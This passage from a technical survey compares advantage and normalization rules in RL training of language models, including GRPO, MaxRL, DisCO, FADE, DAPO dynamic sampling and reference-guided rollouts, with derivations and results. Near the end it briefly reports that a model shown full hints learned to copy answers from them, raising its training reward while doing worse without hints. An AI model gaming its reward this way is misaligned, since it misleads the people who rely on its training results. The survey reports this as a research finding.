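| Batch-level normalization | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| No division | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

GRPO beat the undivided rule on all three sets, by 2.1, 2.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Its lead over batch-level normalization was smaller, at 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 points. Batch-level normalization divides the rewards for all questions in a step by the same number, so this smaller lead is the part of the gain that can be attributed to reweighting questions. With only three runs per rule, the 1.8-point lead on hard problems is less than twice its standard error.

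The timing partly fits the theory. All three rules performed about equally for the first 100 steps, when the questions that produced any update had similar success rates and hence similar values of σ. GRPO pulled ahead between steps 100 and 300 as success rates spread out, and then its lead stopped growing. Ge and colleagues link this plateau to increasing interference between questions, though they grant that on the easy set the model was running out of problems to improve on. The condition on the average of σ held from the beginning, even though GRPO had no visible advantage in the first 100 steps, so they treat it as necessary for a benefit but not sufficient.

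Dividing by the group's standard deviation did not help in every setting. When Ge and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 MATH problems and tested it on the same problems, accuracy late in training was 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. They attribute this partly to the small size of the groups, since with eight samples the division can change the relative weight of two questions by a factor of at most about 1.5. The model also solved 68% of the problems before training began, which left few questions that could produce an update, and those had similar success rates. An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* said that normalization "consistently improves" stability and convergence. The later experiments support a narrower claim, that normalization helps when the questions still producing updates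 differ widely in difficulty.

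## Other ways to weight hard and easy questions

Mean-centring maximizes the average success rate, and GRPO maximizes an arcsine transform of it. A trainer can choose almost any other increasing function of the success rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to turn such a function into an advantage formula, and how to recover the function from an existing formula. This makes methods easier to compare, although some of their reported gains come from changes the function does not capture.

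### From an objective to an advantage and back

Suppose a rule multiplies the average score of the correct answers by $\omega_+$ and that of the wrong answers by $\omega_-$, so that one question's update is $\omega_+\bar s_+-\omega_-\bar s_-$. Both multipliers may depend on the fraction of correct answers. Since the two average scores tend to $\nabla_\theta p/p$ and $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, in large groups the rule performs gradient ascent on a function $f(p)$ with slope

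$$f'(p)=\frac{\omega_+(p)}{p}+\frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}$$

This slope is the difficulty weight. To go the other way, the trainer picks $f$ and multiplies each mean-centred advantage by the slope at the group mean:

$$A_i=f'(\mu)\,(r_i-\mu)$$

Choosing $f(p)=p$ leaves the mean-centred advantage unchanged, and choosing $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ gives GRPO.

The table compares five objectives. The fourth is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. As before, only the ratios between a row's weights matter.

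| Objective $f(p)$ | $f$ at 5%, 50%, 95% | Weight $f'(p)$ | $f'$ at 5% | $f'$ at 50% | $f'$ at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.45, 1.57, 2.69 | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |
| $\log p$ | −3.00, −0.69, −0.05 | $1/p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| $1-(1-p)^8$ | 0.34, 0.996, ≈1 | $8(1-p)^7$ | 5.59 | 0.063 | ≈0 |
| $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | −2.94, 0, 2.94 | $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ | 21.1 | 4 | 21.1 |

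A question with a 5% success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate under GRPO's objective, 10 times under $\log p$ and about 89 times under pass@8. GRPO's weight is lowest at 50% and rises to 2.3 times that value again at 95%, whereas the weight under $\log p$ falls by about half between 50% and 95%.

These weights assume large groups. With groups of eight, a rule that multiplies advantages by $1/\mu$ never multiplies them by more than 8, however hard the question is.

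### Dividing by the mean reward

Supervised classifiers usually learn by maximizing the log-probability of the right label. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions with a checker. Its method, MaxRL, maximizes $\log p$, the log-probability of producing a correct answer. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla_\theta p/p$, which equals the average score of a correct answer, so a trainer can estimate it by averaging the scores of the correct answers in a group.

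The objective also has an interpretation in terms of repeated attempts. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms reward the model for succeeding at least once in many attempts, which matters most on questions it rarely gets right.

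In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group mean and then divides by it:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\mu}$$

MaxRL skips a question if no answer is correct. Otherwise, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1. In a group of eight, each correct answer gets +7 if it is the only one, +1 if four are correct, and +0.14 if seven are correct. The coefficient on the contrast between correct and wrong answers is $1-\mu$. Unlike GRPO, MaxRL therefore gives a larger coefficient to a group with one success (0.875) than to an evenly split group (0.5).

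A finite group again weakens the preference for hard questions. Averaging $1-\mu$ over all groups with at least one success, and dividing by $p(1-p)$, gives the exact weight

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}$$

For groups of eight, MaxRL's weight is 6.0 at a 5% success rate and 1.98 at 50%, a ratio of 3, compared with 10 for $\log p$ and 1.33 for GRPO at the same group size. Larger groups bring MaxRL closer to $\log p$, so extra samples change its objective as well as reducing noise. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on this result with a family of objectives between the plain success rate and $\log p$, each with an unbiased estimator at a finite group size.

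Tajwar and colleagues first tested the idea on image classification, where they could also maximize the likelihood directly. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched direct maximization, while REINFORCE with a baseline barely improved on its low initial success rate. They then trained a network of about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

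The language-model experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with groups of 16. On four test sets, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test set, MaxRL's pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained model. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k. Users can benefit from needing fewer samples only if they have a reliable checker to pick out the correct answers.

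This is good evidence for MaxRL over GRPO, but the main comparison on the larger models does not show whether giving more weight to hard questions helped, or giving less to easy ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's high weight on very easy questions contributes to its loss of pass@k, and leave that for later work. MaxRL as published requires binary rewards.

### Rewarding one success in K tries

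A trainer who cares about success within a fixed number of attempts can maximize pass@K directly. This weights each question by $K(1-p)^{K-1}$, where $(1-p)^{K-1}$ is the chance that the other $K-1$ attempts all fail. Once a question is likely to be solved within $K$ attempts, improving on it further adds almost nothing to the objective.

Weights this steep can discard useful information from questions of medium difficulty. One remedy is to mix pass@K advantages with ordinary GRPO advantages, giving pass@K a larger share on easier questions. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that, unless $K$ is small compared with the group size, this mixture is nearly the same as multiplying GRPO's advantages by $1-\mu$. This gives a difficulty weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.4 at a 5% success rate, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. They also point out that the training recipe for the language model Kimi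 1.5 achieves the same effect without changing the advantages, by sampling questions more often the more the model fails on them.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) test how steeply the weight should vary with difficulty. They multiply the contrast by $p(1-p)^\alpha$, so the difficulty weight is $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$. Up to a constant, this is the pass@K weight with $K=\alpha$, and $\alpha=1$ gives plain mean-centring. They rescale the rules to the same peak so that a steeper rule does not also lower the effective learning rate.

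On competitive programming problems, $\alpha=2$ improved pass@k by 5% over GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. The results for a 32-billion-parameter model fitted $\alpha=1$ better. Decugis and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between information and noise. The model may learn more from a rare success, but groups with rare successes give noisier gradients. If all questions were equally informative, weighting the contrast by $p(1-p)$ would be best, because it gives the noisiest questions the least influence. By their estimate, at an average success rate of 50%, $\alpha=3$ is worthwhile only if hard questions carry at least 2.25 times as much information as the average question. The best exponent therefore depends on the model and on how far training has progressed.

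### DisCO and equal weight on every contrast

The method DisCO comes from Li and colleagues, who object that GRPO gives the contrast too little weight on very easy and very hard questions. In its basic form, DisCO draws one correct answer $o$ and one wrong answer $o'$ to the same question and maximizes the average of

$$s_\theta(o)-s_\theta(o')$$

Here $s_\theta$ measures how likely the model is to write an answer, either as the average log-probability of its tokens or as their average probability ratio to the previous model. Every mixed question counts equally. With coefficients of 1 on both sides, the formula for $f'$ gives $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, so apart from the division by length, the method maximizes log-odds. DisCO therefore removes difficulty bias if improvement is measured in log-odds, but if it is measured in success rate, DisCO favours very easy and very hard questions more strongly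 than GRPO does.

The full version also concentrates on the wrong answers that the model finds most likely:

$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{o'}\exp\!\left(\frac{s_\theta(o')-s_\theta(o)}{\tau}\right)$$

A small $\tau$ puts most of the weight on the most likely wrong answers. This helps when there are many wrong answers for one correct answer, and the model would hardly ever write most of the wrong ones again. DisCO also replaces clipping with a penalty that applies only when an update moves the model too far from its previous version.

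Li and colleagues trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers of up to 8,000 tokens for each problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six test sets. DAPO is a GRPO variant with separate upper and lower clipping limits. The version tested here omits DAPO's usual step of discarding groups whose answers all score the same.

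| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.6 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 59.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.3 | 57.5 |
| DAPO | 47.3 | 57.0 |
| DisCO, probability ratio | 52.4 | 62.7 |
| DisCO, log-probability | 53.3 | 62.5 |

DisCO beats GRPO by 6.7 to 7.6 points for the smaller model and 3.3 to 3.5 for the larger one, but only part of this lead can come from the difficulty weight. When Li and colleagues restored clipping in the basic version, entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens) collapsed and accuracy fell. The full version also beat the basic one, although both weight questions similarly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for DisCO as a whole than for log-odds as an objective.

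DisCO and MaxRL both strongly favour hard questions, but on questions the model answers correctly 95% of the time, DisCO's weight is about 20 times MaxRL's before any rescaling. Both methods beat GRPO, so these results don't establish how much weight easy questions should get.

### Learning from successes or from failures

The difficulty weight does not determine how much of an update comes from rewarding correct answers and how much from penalizing wrong ones. Setting $\omega_+=p$ and $\omega_-=0$ gives $f'(p)=1$, and so does setting $\omega_+=0$ and $\omega_-=1-p$, which ignores every correct answer. On average the two rules update the model in the same direction, but they train noticeably different models.

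Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on only their correct answers or only their wrong ones, using 7,500 mathematics problems and eight answers to each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on correct answers did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but worse with more than eight. Trained only on wrong answers, it did better than the untrained model at most numbers of attempts up to 256, and often matched GRPO. Qwen3-4B trained only on wrong answers scored 94.0% on the MATH test set with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO.

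These differences must come from the noise of finite samples or from details of the implementation, such as making several updates per batch, and not from the objective or σ. For a single question, the two training objectives as Zhu and colleagues define them are $p$ and $-(1-p)$, which have the same gradient, so the two procedures would produce the same model if the gradients were exact.

Rewarding a sampled answer takes probability away from all the alternatives, including correct answers that the trainer did not sample. Penalizing a wrong answer passes its probability to the alternatives, with more going to those that were already likely. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy dropped quickly when they trained on correct answers and stayed near its original level when they trained on wrong ones. They therefore propose training on both but giving the correct answers less weight.

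*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in distilled models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 36.4% after training on both correct and wrong answers, 35.0% after training on wrong answers only, and 34.0% after training on correct answers only. Its average scores on four tests unlike the training data were 44.9%, 46.1% and 44.1%, in the same order.

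This experiment is less clean, because Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's advantages first and then dropped either the correct or the wrong answers. By the formula for $f'$, keeping only the correct answers gives a difficulty weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and keeping only the wrong ones gives $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At a success rate of 5%, these weights are 4.4 and 0.23. The comparison therefore changes how much each question counts as well as which answers are used, and here the division by σ does affect the weights.

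Decugis and colleagues separate the two choices by starting from plain mean-centring, without σ, and dividing only the advantages of wrong answers by a constant $\delta$. Weakening the penalties ($\delta>1$) made entropy collapse. Strengthening them ($\delta<1$) gave fast early progress, but rewards later deteriorated and pass@100 fell. The cause appears to be in the model's output layer, where the changes became concentrated in a single direction. Wrong answers differ so much that their updates largely cancel, leaving only what they have in common.

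Zhu and colleagues found that learning from failure preserved variety, while Decugis and colleagues found that it reduced variety, but only later in training. The two studies used different tasks and rules, so both findings may hold, for different stages of a run.

FADE, the method that Decugis and colleagues propose, changes both settings as training proceeds:

$$A_i=(1-\mu)^{\alpha-1}\times\begin{cases}r_i-\mu & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ (r_i-\mu)/\delta & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

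The exponent $\alpha$ depends on a running average of the success rate. It is 3 when the average is 30%, 1.5 at 50%, and 1 at 60% or higher, so the preference for hard questions fades as the model improves. The divisor $\delta$ stays at 1 until entropy falls below half its initial value. It then drops to a minimum of 0.3, which strengthens the penalties.

The models trained on 25,000 programming problems. The 7-billion-parameter model reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed rule, and the 32-billion-parameter model 2,000 steps earlier. Both parts of the method contributed, since entropy collapsed without the changing $\delta$ and the model lost variety without the changing $\alpha$.

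### Answers that are already likely

A difficulty weight sets how much each question counts, but it treats all correct answers to one question alike. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied how the probabilities of those answers change when GRPO trains a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After training on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts each, the model did better than the original when allowed up to 16 attempts, but worse when allowed several hundred. Researchers call this pattern sharpening. Correct proofs that were already likely became more likely, while the least likely correct proofs in each group almost never gained probability.

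Dividing by σ cannot cause this preference directly, because all correct answers in a group receive the same advantage. He and colleagues suspect the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Suppose each possible answer has its own parameter, and a question has two correct answers with probabilities of 40% and 4%. The model writes the first ten times as often, so the exact policy gradient for its parameter is ten times as large. A difficulty weight multiplies both gradients equally, so it doesn't change that ratio.

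Their remedy lowers the reward for correct proofs that the model already finds likely:

$$r_i=R_i\left(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and the rank is 0 for the most likely answer in the group. A valid proof earns 0.75 if it is the most likely answer and almost 1 if it is the least likely. Making more updates per batch also helped, because clipping stops raising the probability of likely proofs first, and later updates then raise the probability of less likely ones.

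During one pass through the training theorems, the original model solved 7,707, standard GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the new reward solved 8,023. Adding a second update per batch raised the last figure to 8,065. The modified runs also used a stronger KL penalty, but in a separate run, that change alone prevented the drop in performance at many attempts without improving much on the original model.

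For any one theorem, pass@K depends only on the total probability of all valid proofs, so neglecting a rare proof does not lower pass@K if common proofs gain the probability it loses. Any reduction in pass@K then has to come from other theorems, for instance if the neglected style of proof would have solved them.

### When a flat weight is neutral

Bay and Yearick describe the weight of plain mean-centring as flat. A flat weight is neutral only if the goal is single-attempt accuracy averaged over the training questions, and other goals call for other weights.

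In the earlier example, a change raises average accuracy by moving one question from 50% to 53% and another from 5% to 3%. A user who can make eight attempts and check the results gains little on the first question, because its pass@8 was already 99.6%. On the second question, pass@8 falls from 33.7% to 21.6%. A flat weight would favour this change even though it is a clear loss for this user.

The mix of easy and hard questions in the training set also acts as a weighting. Suppose the set has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, but users ask both kinds equally often. If every question has the same weight, the hard ones get a tenth of the total weight, but they should get half to match what users ask. Removing easy questions before training, as Decugis and colleagues did for their larger model, has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero.

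Even when average accuracy is the goal, a flat weight may not be the best way to reach it. Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on the GSM8K word problems for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO, which has a flat weight, reached its best single-attempt test accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook RLOO at around 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

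## Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

The rules above differ in how they weight groups that mix right and wrong answers, but they all give every answer zero advantage when the whole group is right or the whole group is wrong, because each reward then equals the group mean. Comparing the answers in such a group leaves the model unchanged, even though the trainer has spent compute generating and checking them.

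With mean-centring, these zeros do not bias the average update, as explained earlier, but they do waste sampling effort. They also make each update noisier, because fewer questions contribute to it, and the model learns nothing from questions it never solves.

### How often groups are unanimous

If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore

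$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the chance that every answer gets the same reward is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 10% or 90%, and 66% at 5% or 95%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math success rates. As a check, they also drew smaller groups directly from the 64 logged attempts per problem.

| Share of unanimous groups | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
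| Formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| Drawn from the log | 59% | 43% | 30% | not computed | not computed |

In this calculation, 11.2% of the problems produce unanimous groups at every group size. Llama either failed or solved each of these problems in all 64 attempts, so the formula treats their success rates as exactly 0 or 1.

That floor exists partly because the log has only 64 attempts per problem. A problem with a true success rate of 1% fails all 64 about 53% of the time, but a group of several hundred answers to it would probably be mixed. The 17% estimate for groups of 64 also seems too high, since each problem's 64 attempts form one such group and only 11.2% of those groups were unanimous. The formula overestimates because chance pushes some measured rates closer to 0 or 1 than the true rates.

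The share also changes during training. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the number of all-correct groups kept rising as the model improved. Larger groups reduce the share but require more samples per question. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the Shopee LLM Team first removed questions that smaller models nearly always solved, then sampled more answers per question, which cut the rate of unanimous groups by 17%.

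### DAPO's dynamic sampling

DAPO removes unanimous groups and samples more questions to replace them. One training step works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of questions and samples $G$ answers to each from the current model.
2. It scores the answers and discards every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
3. It puts the remaining questions, with their answers, into a buffer.
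4. If the buffer is not yet full, it draws another batch of questions and repeats the process without updating the model.
5. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the model.

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B on full batches of 512 questions with 16 answers each, adding its changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five changes. This gain was measured on top of the other four and might have been different if dynamic sampling had come first. The ScaleRL study, discussed below, tested removing unanimous groups separately.

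The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. Many of the discarded samples came from mixed groups left over once the batch was full, so the team saved those groups for the next batch. *DAPO* argues that extra samples need not add much time if the whole system has to wait for the longest answers anyway, since the samples are generated in parallel. Its model also reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling.

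In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), by contrast, dynamic sampling with groups of eight added over 25% to the time per step. Accuracy stopped improving after about step 75, and a run without dynamic sampling did better. The paper's explanation is that its sampling rule may remove all the correct answers to a question and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's rule cannot do this, because it keeps or discards all of a question's answers together. The result is therefore weak evidence against DAPO, unless the experiment used DAPO's rule and the paper misdescribed it.

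### Refilling the batch or resampling the question

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, a trainer can replace the group with one for another question, as DAPO does, or keep sampling the same question until the rewards differ. People often confuse these two rules, which have different effects on what the model learns. For example, *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO)*, a documentation page for the training library RLinf, describes dynamic sampling as resampling until a group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

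Refilling the batch with other questions mainly enlarges the effective batch. If 44% of groups are unanimous, a batch of 512 questions contains about 287 mixed groups, and the trainer has to draw about 914 questions to get 512. The filter discards hard questions more often, but this doesn't change the relative weights of the questions, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. The average update becomes about 1.8 times as long because it no longer includes those zeros, and a smaller learning rate can undo that.

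*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter biases training toward questions of medium difficulty. Most groups that pass the filter do come from such questions, but so do most groups that produce an update in ordinary GRPO. Its stronger objection is that refilling the batch gives the model no new way to learn from hard questions. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more samples for them.

Resampling the same question until its group is mixed changes the objective. The ordinary average update equals the average over mixed groups multiplied by the chance of getting one. Resampling guarantees a mixed group, so that chance drops out and the question's weight is multiplied by

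$$\frac{1}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

The table shows the effect for groups of eight. The last two columns give the weight on a small rise in success rate, relative to the same rise at 50%. Success rates of 90%, 95% and 99% give the same values as 10%, 5% and 1%.

| Success rate | Weight multiplied by | Relative weight, mean-centring | Relative weight, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.74 | 2.19 |
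| 5% | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.93 |
| 1% | 12.9 | 12.8 | 18.1 |

Without resampling, GRPO's relative weight for groups of eight never exceeds 1.43, so resampling can have a far larger effect than dividing by σ. In groups of two, the chance of a mixed group is $2p(1-p)$, and mean-centring with resampling maximizes log-odds exactly, as does the basic form of DisCO apart from its division by length. Resampling also requires many more answers when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. At a 1% success rate, the trainer needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 answers, on average to get a mixed group. If the model cannot solve a question at all, the trainer will sample forever unless a limit is set.

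The simulated run that Bay and Yearick label "DAPO" resampled the same questions. Performance on the hardest quarter of questions improved faster than with GRPO or plain mean-centring, but the run used 3.5 times as many samples. The extra weight on hard questions would produce such a lead, so the run is not evidence that DAPO's own rule has this effect.

Researchers can deliberately change the weights by discarding some mixed groups as well as the unanimous ones. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) kept a question only if at least half of its answers were wrong and at least one was best in its group. They also permanently removed questions on which more than 80% of the answers succeeded. This worked better than discarding only unanimous groups for their method, which trains the model to tell the best answers from the rest.

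### Filtering and unstable training on hard questions

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group leaves the model unchanged only if the loss has no terms besides the group comparison. Many recipes add a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which act on every answer, including those with zero advantage. If all the answers fail in nearly every group, these terms can make up much of the update.

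Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested a filter that removes unanimous groups from these terms too. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of 16 on problems it had solved at most once in 16 attempts. With both terms on, training became unstable and entropy exploded. The filter reduced the instability, but it returned when the model sampled a rare correct answer. Removing both terms gave the most stable training and a higher reward.

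Unanimous groups were therefore only part of the cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong updates toward rare successes, combined with the entropy bonus, make the model's output increasingly random. But on easier problems, with success rates between 30% and 60%, they found that training with the KL and entropy terms gave the best reward because these terms stopped entropy from collapsing. Their final recipe used no filter on either set of problems.

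### Giving unanimous groups an advantage

Discarding a unanimous group throws away information about whether its answers were right. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) use this information in a method called RL-ZVP. It gives answers positive advantages in all-correct groups and negative advantages in all-wrong groups, and scales these advantages by the entropy at each token. In all-correct groups, tokens where the model was more uncertain get larger advantages. RL-ZVP improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 8.61 percentage points.

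A simplified version shows what such advantages do to the objective. Suppose every answer in an all-correct group gets $+c$ and every answer in an all-wrong group gets $-c$, whatever the entropy. All-correct groups occur with probability $p^G$ and the average score of their answers is $\nabla_\theta p/p$. The same calculation for all-wrong groups gives a total addition to the difficulty weight of

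$$c\,\big[p^{G-1}+(1-p)^{G-1}\big]$$

The addition is positive, so on average it raises the success rate, and it is largest for very easy and very hard questions. With mean-centring, groups of eight and $c=1$, it increases the weight at a 5% success rate from 0.875 to 1.57 and hardly changes the weight at 50%. If the model can never solve a question, the success rate has no gradient, so the updates from the penalties average to zero and any single one is noise.

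Entropy scaling also assumes that the tokens where the model was uncertain deserve the credit. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) questions this and proposes a signal, CPO, which uses contrasting predictions to estimate how likely each token is to be correct. When training used only unanimous groups, CPO beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. This supports the objection to entropy, though both methods got some signal from groups that give GRPO none.

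Other results for RL-ZVP are harder to interpret. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), training with RL-ZVP raised the language-task score of a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 25.2 to 29.0, but that gain includes the effect of ordinary GRPO training on mixed groups. *Each Prompt Matters* applied RL-ZVP to the roughly 5% of groups that remained unanimous after other measures, so the finished model's scores do not show how much RL-ZVP contributed.

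Bay and Yearick mention a simpler alternative, which is to compare every reward with a fixed baseline instead of the group mean. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct answer gets +0.5 and a wrong one gets −0.5, even when every answer in the group gets the same reward. Because the baseline does not depend on the answer, the average update is still the policy gradient and all questions keep equal weight.

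Using a constant baseline usually makes the update noisier. At a success rate of 5%, the mean square of the advantages is 0.25 with a constant of 0.5 and 0.0475 with the success rate as the baseline. If the scores of different answers are unrelated vectors of equal length, the constant makes the variance of the update about five times as large for the same average signal.

A baseline shared by the whole batch works similarly. REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean reward of the batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) found that REINFORCE++ was less stable than GRPO and that a small vision-language model struggled to learn with it. These results fit the noise argument, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of the baseline.

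### Adding correct answers to all-failure groups

Penalizing failures does not show the model what a correct answer looks like. Graded rewards can rank the failures, as discussed below, but with binary rewards the trainer has to get a correct answer from elsewhere, most obviously from a reference solution written by a person or a stronger model.

Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*. On five competition test sets of 30 questions each, the model trained with plain GRPO solved 64.0% of the questions within 12 attempts. When the reference solution replaced one failure in each all-failure group during training, the model solved 56.7%, or 11 fewer of the 150 questions.

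A short derivation explains how a correct answer can be a bad example. Let $\nu(r)$ be the probability that the model writes the reference $r$, given that it answers correctly. The overall probability of the reference is then $\pi_\theta(r)=p\,\nu(r)$, and

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r)=\nabla_\theta\log p+\nabla_\theta\log\nu(r)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log p$ raises the success rate. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\nu(r)$ moves probability from the model's other correct solutions to the reference solution. This second term averages to zero if the trainer samples from the model's own correct answers, but with a fixed reference it makes the model imitate wording and steps it would rarely produce on its own.

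Wang and colleagues' Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG) is designed to stay closer to the model's own answers. For each all-failure group, the trainer generates eight more answers, in some of which the model continues from the opening of the reference. The trainer inserts up to four correct answers, at most one of which starts from the reference, and prefers those the model wrote without help. It uses the reference itself only if all eight attempts fail. ARG also learns how much of the reference to reveal, giving more credit to successes in which the model wrote the less predictable part.

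ARG solved 67.3% of the questions within 12 attempts. Eight additional attempts without guidance gave 60.0%, below plain GRPO, so more sampling and more weight on hard questions were not enough to improve on GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, ARG solved 70.0%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO.

Inserted answers also change the difficulty weights. Suppose the model solves a question 1% of the time, and the trainer inserts one correct answer into every group of eight answers that all fail. GRPO then gives the question about 13 times its usual weight, even if the inserted answer matches the model's own correct solutions.

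Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization (RGPO), from Phan and colleagues, also uses a reference to guide some answers but keeps those answers out of the group. If the model fails a question, it sees a little more of the reference as a hint on the next pass through the data. If it succeeds without help, the hint shrinks. RGPO uses a guided answer only if it scores higher than every unguided one. It then trains the model, with an ordinary supervised loss, to give that answer to the original question without the hint.

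With Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 19.7%. A simulation showed why checking the guided answers matters. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference was wrong about three of the eight types of decision. RGPO solved 99.5% of the hard test problems and GRPO solved none. Training directly on the reference solved only 12.8%, and accepting guided answers without checking them did about as badly.

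A model can also learn the wrong skill from hints. When Phan and colleagues always showed the complete hint, the model learned to copy the answer from it in a few tokens. Its training reward rose quickly, but it did worse on questions without hints.

### Adding failures to all-correct groups

When every answer in a group is correct, training needs incorrect answers to compare them with. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this by training only on problems for which all eight initial answers were correct. They tested two Qwen3 models on eight sets of mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following tasks.

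The simplest method pretends that the group contained $k$ additional answers with a reward of zero. Using the $G+k-1$ convention for the standard deviation, each real answer then gets the advantage

$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}$$

In a group of eight correct answers, each answer's normalized advantage is 0.47 with two added zeros and 0.97 with eight. The zeros have no text attached, so training makes every sampled answer more likely without making any particular answer less likely. Good solutions and lucky ones get the same advantage. Like training on correct answers alone, this may strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

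Real wrong answers provide something to push against, but their content matters. The table gives average scores after training on the saturated problems.

| Change to all-correct groups | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO, no change | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Correct reasoning with a wrong final answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
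| Given opening, continued to a wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Wrong solution written from scratch | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Yang and colleagues found that adding zeros helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one at every number of zeros they tried. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution was also harmful. The 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 27.4% under GRPO. Nearly all the text in such an example is sound reasoning, which training then makes less likely.

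The best method prompted the model itself to write two incorrect solutions for each group of eight. Because these errors are deliberate, they may not resemble the mistakes the model makes when it is trying to be right. The model could already solve the training problems, so most of the benefit must come from what it learned about other questions. The larger model's average rose by 2.5 points over GRPO, but its 2025 AIME accuracy fell from 27.4% to 25.5%. When only 40% of the training problems were saturated, adding wrong solutions to their groups still raised the average score from 38.0 to 39.8.

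## Estimation error in small groups of mixed answers

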